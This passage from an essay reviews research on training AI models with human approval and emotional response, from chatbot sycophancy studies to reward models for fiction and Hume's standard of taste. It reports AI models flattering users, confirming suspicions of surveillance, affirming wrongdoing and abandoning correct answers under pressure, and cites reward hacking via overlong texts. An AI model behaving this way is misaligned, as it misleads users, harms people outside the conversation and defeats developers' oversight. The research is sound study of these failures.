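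In one pattern the researchers describe, a user suspects that colleagues or government agencies are watching them and asks, "am I crazy?" The chatbot then treats a technical glitch or a coincidence as proof. Conversations most often risked distorting a user's beliefs when the chatbot validated what the user already believed. The chatbot rarely invented something outright.

Severe cases are uncommon. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were riskier, and about 8% of them had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm.

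Ratings were lower when users recognised that something had gone wrong. Some had sent a romantic partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say that they regretted it or that "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that users had acted against their values in this way received far fewer thumbs-up than average. But ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it.

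A later reaction can reveal some harms that an immediate one misses, just as a second reading might show that a story is sentimental. But if a chatbot confirms someone's belief in a conspiracy theory, that person may still be grateful a month later, and the later reaction would miss the harm too.

These ratings don't prove that users prefer misleading replies. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have been rewarding useful help elsewhere in it. The researchers couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

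Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of reward model that Anthropic-style training would use, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful deference, generated 32 replies to each and had the reward model select among them. Selecting more strongly for replies it scored highly made little difference to how many had the potential to disempower users. So the reward model neither shared nor corrected the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

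### Why agreement feels good

Earlier research had shown that sycophancy can be dangerous for people who are already vulnerable to manipulation or delusion. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined its effects on people in general. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour.

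The Decoder gives an example from the study in which someone asked whether it had been acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person. The harm in such cases falls partly on the other person, who never used the chatbot and so doesn't get to rate its reply. For example, someone who quarrels with another person over a funeral may give a high rating to a reply that tells her she did nothing wrong.

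In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt more cared for and more recognised for their strengths, but they didn't rate its practical advice and new perspectives significantly higher.

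The researchers then gave 500 people short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice.

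A reward based on these choices would teach a model to make people feel understood, which might be worthwhile if the feeling brought the benefits it usually brings between friends. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,364 people over three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than those who used a neutral one. But they didn't feel more understood by other people or become more willing to admit they might be wrong. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot.

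This difference is small, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so agreement may do less harm in everyday use.

Another of their experiments, with 1,099 people, partly conflicts with the idea that flattery damages relationships. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were just as able to consider that person's perspective. Flattery may make people less willing to apologise without making them think worse of the other person, or the results may differ because the two teams used different chatbots and comparisons.

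### When approval says nothing about accuracy

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how accurate a chatbot is with how much people like it. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and two sycophantic versions to support the user, one gently and one strongly. A baseline version had no special instructions.

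The four versions scored almost the same on ordinary knowledge questions. Naveed and Fain then had a simulated user repeatedly dispute the model's answers and argue for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales:

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
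|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Gently sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly liked the objective version least. Ratings of the other three barely differed, even though their accuracy under pressure ranged from about 60% down to 9%. A developer who trained on these ratings would push the model away from the objective version and have almost no reason to prefer the baseline to the version that gave way nearly every time.

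Responses more flattering than the baseline's didn't win more approval, which is mildly reassuring. If this holds more widely, training on approval might not push a model towards ever more extreme flattery, because users would stop rewarding it. But the baseline was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views about 72% to 80% of the time on three tests where an even split would be 50%.

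The study can't show that people would knowingly accept wrong answers for the sake of agreement, because nobody rated the conversations that tested accuracy. The instructions also changed the chatbot's warmth, not just its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement. A more tactful version might stay as accurate and earn better ratings.

### What approval gets right

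Despite the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users will complain, for example, when a reply doesn't answer their question. The regretful Claude users also gave low ratings to conversations that had harmed them. Approval is much less reliable when a reply's fault is that it pleases the user.

Many people also want a chatbot to disagree with them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' test, 227 of the 500 participants chose the neutral or challenging chatbot, and those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A developer could learn from these choices. But a single model trained on everyone's choices together may talk to all of them the way the majority prefers, as happened with hopeful endings in the earlier example.

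Letting each person choose a style would avoid this, but it would also give flattery to everyone who wants it. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice would be enough, because most of their participants still picked the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives.

### From advice to fiction

Most of this evidence concerns advice, opinions or persuasion, and none of the studies asked people to judge a story. Advice needs to be right about a person's situation, and feeling understood can keep them from noticing that it's wrong. If a story about grief relies on easy emotional tricks, the usual result is a mediocre story, which is much less serious than a false belief or a broken friendship.

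Flattery can still affect creative writing when users ask for comments on their own work, because the comments can partly reflect what the users already think of it. Naveed and Fain had their four versions assess arguments, mathematical solutions and poems. When the user added that they really liked the piece, the baseline's comments became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 65.2% for the objective version.

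This bias doesn't always make people's writing worse. In another experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Users of the objective version added the most words, but a language model's quality grades for the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions. The emails were short and had a clear purpose, so honest criticism may matter more for a poem or a novel.

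Fiction and advice can also overlap. Suppose Mila's last conversation with Kai was an argument, and she asks a chatbot for a story in which he forgives her. The story may make her cry and comfort her, and she knows it is invented. If the chatbot then adds that the real Kai had certainly forgiven her, it is claiming something it can't know. Sharma and colleagues found that claims about what other people think or feel were the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs. Mila might give both replies a thumbs-up, and a reward based on her reaction would encourage the chatbot to make such claims as well as write such stories.

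## The case for emotional response as one signal among several

Readers' reactions can mislead a developer but still contain useful information. A reader who cries at a story shows that something in it affected her, which a grammar check can't detect. The third view accepts her reaction as evidence if she is suited to judging the work and reads it in suitable circumstances, and if the developer checks her reaction against other evidence.

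### Hume's judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume argued that some people's feelings are better evidence of a work's merit than other people's, even though he started from the idea that beauty exists in the mind of the person contemplating a thing. He thought nobody believes that all feelings are equally right when two works are far apart in merit. He wrote that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal would be like claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

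Emotional response also depends on circumstances. Hume compared judging a work to an experiment, which fails if the person is upset or inattentive. He wanted critics to read a work more than once, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" confuses the first reading, and because some florid writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome.

He gave a good judge five marks. The last column suggests how a developer might look for each one in annotators:

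| Mark | What the judge can do | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | Notice small merits and faults | Plant a fault in a good passage and ask what is wrong |
| Practice | Draw on long experience of that kind of work | Ask what the person has read in the genre |
| Comparison | Rank a work against better and worse ones | Include stories of widely different standards |
| Freedom from prejudice | Set aside personal interests and adopt the intended audience's position | Hide who wrote the text |
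| Good sense | See how the parts fit together and serve the work's purpose | Ask for reasons that others can check against the text |

Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

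Fiction has nothing like the key in the barrel that proved Hume's wine tasters right, so his critics accuse him of arguing in a circle. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's version of the charge, in which good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with Hume's five qualities, and people with those qualities are those who approve good works. A developer would repeat the circle by hiring annotators because they like prize-winning fiction and then asking them which fiction deserves prizes.

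Kivy replied that we can recognise most of the qualities without first deciding which works are good. For example, we can test good sense on matters of fact. He also thought that people with sensitive emotions in general are likely to have delicate taste. Windsor rejects this last claim because Hume advised people with easily stirred emotions to cultivate their taste, which suggests they don't already have it. If Windsor is right, a developer shouldn't assume that readers who cry easily are better judges.

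Windsor's own reply relies on the test of time. Homer has pleased readers in many countries for centuries, and we can know this without identifying the good critics first. People can draw rough rules from such works, then recognise a delicate judge by whether she notices the merits and faults those rules describe. Windsor admits that the test is imperfect. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, while Thomas Kinkade has been very popular. Works may also last partly because people keep encountering them, as Cutting's experiment with Impressionist paintings suggests. Still, a developer can use old works to help select judges, who can then evaluate a new story without waiting centuries.

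### Learning from an editor's changes

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on skilled writers' edits. Students from graduate writing programmes had revised 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, making about eight changes to each. The researchers treated every edited version as better than its original, and also used quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions.

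An edit is more informative than a choice between two separate stories, because the versions differ only where the editor saw a problem. If an editor cuts Christmas Eve from the story about the golden-haired child, the reward model can learn that Christmas Eve was a fault. Applying the editors' changes to a paragraph one at a time raised the median score by 0.2 per change, although the model had trained only on unedited and fully edited versions.

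They tested their best model on five collections of paired texts:

| Texts compared | Judges | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI writing | Experts | 99.8% |
| Long stories, some human and some AI | Experts | 80.6% |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% |
| Two human texts | Experts | 67.3% |
| Chatbot answers | General users | 51.0% |

The average is 74.3%, but it falls to about 68% without the first collection. A program for detecting AI writing scored 100% on that collection, so a model could do well there without recognising anything else about quality. On pairs of human texts, OpenAI's o1, with no special training, did slightly better than the edit-trained model. The chance-level result on general users' votes may reflect noisy votes, but it also fits the earlier finding that trained and general readers want different things.

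The researchers then used the model to choose among revisions, generating 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts and picking the one with the highest score. Nine professional writers ranked the chosen edit against the original draft and a random edit. The chosen edit's average rank was 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers preferred the higher-scoring version 66% of the time, rising to 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. This shows that the score can be used to select better paragraphs, but the researchers didn't train a generator on it, which would have optimised much harder against the score.

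A later version of the model ran into Hume's circle. The original hadn't learned to reward excellent human writing, so the researchers added to the training data 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by graduate writing students, each scored 7.5. The new model rated award-winning authors far above language models when prompts gave little detail. That may be correct, but nobody had judged the added paragraphs individually, so the model learned partly from the authors' reputations.

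### A reward model that gives reasons

Hume's good judge can also explain a verdict. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that analyses two continuations of a story in writing before choosing one. The analysis covers emotional engagement alongside coherence, originality, consistency of character and whether the continuation follows the outline.

The researchers started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories in which professional screenwriters had chosen the better one without giving reasons. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the reasoning, and kept about 1,400 examples in which its choice matched the screenwriters' whichever story came first. They trained the reward model on these examples, then on the remaining pairs and others where several language models made the same choice, with a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong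 one.

On 500 new pairs, the model matched the screenwriters' choices 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a standard single-number reward model of the same size and 60.0% for Gemini. The paper's abstract describes this as agreement with human judgements of creativity, but the screenwriters chose the better story overall, using criteria such as coherence and dramatic impact. The training rewarded only the final choice, so a model could give a bad reason for finding a death scene moving and still earn full reward if it chose the right story. Its explanations therefore don't establish that it recognises merited responses.

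Li and colleagues then trained a story generator with this reward. On 300 new prompts, people preferred its stories to Gemini's in 59.1% of comparisons, with 15.5% ties. They preferred its stories to those from a version trained the same way on the single-number reward in 62.7% of comparisons. These are better tests than a rising reward because people judged the finished stories. But they don't show that reasoning always helps, since it lowered accuracy in LitBench and gave very uneven results on WritingPreferenceBench.

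### Keeping two scores apart

If a text gets only one overall score, it can ignore the request and still score well because it is moving. To prevent this, Liao, Zhang and colleagues used two models in *RLMR* (2026). One, trained on 200,000 human choices, scores writing quality, including emotional depth. The other checks whether the text meets every explicit requirement, such as a word limit.

For each request, the generator writes several texts. Any text that breaks a requirement loses enough points to fall below the group's average, so training makes texts like it less likely. Liao and colleagues calculate the smallest sufficient penalty as

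δ = (n·r + n·γ − S) / (n − k)

where n is the number of texts, k the number that break a requirement, r the highest score among those k texts, S the sum of all the scores, and γ how far below the average they must fall. Suppose three stories score 8, 8 and 3, and the second is too long. With γ set to 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The long story's score drops to 4, one point below the new average of 5, so only the first story gets encouragement.

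The results for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, show the problem with using either score alone:

| Reward | Writing score | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Simple average of both | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.7% |

With the writing reward alone, texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) on average and followed instructions less well, which Liao and colleagues call reward hacking. The penalty accounts for only part of RLMR's advantage. RLMR also discards groups of texts that offer little to learn from, and without that step its writing score was 7.34.

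A language model gave these writing scores, so the human evaluation matters more. The abstract reports a 72.75% win rate when experts judged the writing. In the body of the paper, RLMR won 45.5% of its comparisons with the writing-only version and 33.5% of those with the simple average, and some of the rest were ties. The abstract's figure equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%, which would be fair only if all the remaining comparisons were ties.

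### Second readings and requested feelings

These three methods combine different kinds of evidence, but none gave readers' feelings a separate score. Feng and colleagues came closest to testing that approach with the train-booking system, which completed more tasks when they rewarded both emotion and task success than when they rewarded emotion alone. Using a separate emotion score for fiction remains a proposal.

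So does training on delayed reactions, such as ratings from the same readers when they reread a story a month later. The experiment with Millais and Kinkade gives some reason to expect ratings of sentimental work to fall more than those of other work, but it used paintings and didn't involve training a model. Delayed ratings also have their own biases. Readers who disliked a story may not return, and a joke or a twist may get a lower rating the second time even if it's just as good. As the generator changes, the developer would have to collect new ratings and wait another month.

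A developer could also reward the feeling a person asked for instead of the strongest one. Hume thought we should judge a work by how well it serves its purpose, which for poetry is to please through the passions and imagination, and for history is to instruct. Suppose a user wants a quietly sad story, represented as a valence of 3 and an arousal of 3 on scales from 1 to 9. Readers rate one story 3 for valence and 4 for arousal, a distance of 1 from the target. They rate a more melodramatic story 2 and 8, a distance of about 5.1. Rewarding closeness to the target would favour the first story, whereas rewarding intensity would favour the melodrama.

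Shu and colleagues tested this kind of target with pictures, but a model estimated the emotion rather than viewers. Stories would be harder because feelings change between the opening and the ending, and these two scales don't separate being moved from other mixed states. Many users also don't know exactly what they want to feel, and a closeness score would penalise a story that surprised them with something better.

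### Two stories on three measures

Return to the two stories about Kai's death, and suppose that a developer collects the two missing measures, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Measure | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| First reaction (readers in ten who cried) | 6 | 2 |
| Same readers' rating after a second reading | 3 | 5 |
| Editor's verdict | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 4.3 | 4.7 |

Story A wins easily on first reaction, but B wins narrowly on the average. The order depends on the weights. If first reaction has weight w and the other two measures share the rest equally, A's lead is

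4w − 2.5(1 − w) = 6.5w − 2.5

so A wins whenever first reaction counts for more than about 38% of the total. The order also depends on how well A holds up. With equal weights, a second-reading score of 4 would bring A level with B, and a 5 would put it ahead despite the editor's objections.

Signals with equal weights may still differ in influence. If editors score nearly every story between 5 and 6 while first reactions range from 0 to 10, the reactions will decide most of the rankings. A developer could instead set a minimum, as RLMR does for explicit requirements, and reject any story that an editor scores below 5. Story A would then fail even if all 100 readers cried, whereas the simple average would give it 5.7 and rank it first. A minimum suits faults that emotional response should never excuse, but it also lets an editor reject a story that readers love.

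### When a second score helps

The earlier invented example shows what an additional score can do during training. Readers' reaction there was q + 2s, where q is craft and s is provocation, and a story's true value was q − 0.5s². Suppose an editor's score is q − s, because the editor dislikes any provocation, even the small amount that does almost no harm. The average of the two scores is q + 0.5s. Training on each reward until value peaks gives:

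| Reward | Highest true value |
|---|---|
| Readers' reaction | 0.125 |
| Editor's score | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 2.0 |

Averaging the readers' and editor's scores works better than using either alone because their errors point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The readers' scores push the model towards melodrama, while the editor's push it towards stories with too little feeling. A developer who trusts the editor more therefore still has a good reason to keep emotional response as a signal. But if provocation impresses the editor as easily as it does the readers, averaging the scores doesn't help.

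Even the average of the two scores fails if training goes far enough, and a real model could learn to exploit a feature that both scores overvalue, such as elegant vocabulary. Adding a score therefore allows more training, but the stories still need checking by some other means.

### Whose taste the panel represents

Expert judgement costs more than upvotes. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu paid $100 for ten rankings, each of three texts. Each ranking compares three pairs, so one expert judgement on each of LitBench's 43,827 training pairs would cost about $146,000 at that rate. A large AI company could afford this, but longer stories would cost more, and there may not be enough qualified people to keep judging a model's writing as the model changes.

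Fashion and self-interest can also affect experts' judgments. Hume thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan and the essayist Joseph Addison as equals, yet Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has lasted at least as well as anything by Addison. A blog post, *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?*, notes that writers may not want AI to succeed at their job, while people who work on language models may want it to. Its author, who had read little metafiction and mostly disliked it, also found OpenAI's story about Mila and Kai hard to judge. The post proposes scoring specific qualities and letting readers decide which ones they care about.

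In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the writer Gwern raises the more basic objection that "preference learning" hardly learns anyone's preferences, because it predicts what is popular and treats disagreement as noise. An online commenter on the essay suggested collecting many judgements from people with good taste, such as professional editors and literary scouts, or using sales, awards and reviews. They accepted that tastes differ in the details and that developers shouldn't optimise a single standard too hard.

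Gwern replied that a panel of editors would repeat the existing mistake with different people. There is no single quality for the panel to measure, so averaging the editors' ratings produces another compromise between tastes. He thinks the damage is greatest when developers select very hard, such as by picking one text in 10,000, because the text with the highest average score may be far from anyone's favourite. He had asked the developer of a major image generator how much of its rating data reflected individual taste, and the developer didn't know.

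This objection is strong against averaging the judgments of editors who disagree about style, because opposing tastes cancel out, as in the earlier example of readers divided over long sentences. It's weaker against using editors to catch faults that almost nobody wants, such as a plot that contradicts itself. The trained readers described earlier also agreed with each other much more than general readers did.

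Hume allowed for part of Gwern's point. He thought some differences of taste were blameless, and suggested a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further, arguing that good judges set the standard because their joint verdict includes such differences, not because they all agree. A developer could follow this reading by recording who gave each rating and training the model to predict each judge's ratings. A user who likes lush prose could then get stories that editors who share that taste would like.

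Gwern wants developers to model individuals. He also wants them to measure variety across many outputs, which a score for a single story cannot do. In one of his proposed tests, a model repeatedly expands a summary into a story and then summarises the story, and its score is the number of rounds before it repeats itself. He wants such tests to run automatically because human ratings are slow, expensive and increasingly produced with AI. A panel of editors would have this last problem too, since an editor paid for a reaction might submit a language model's guess instead.
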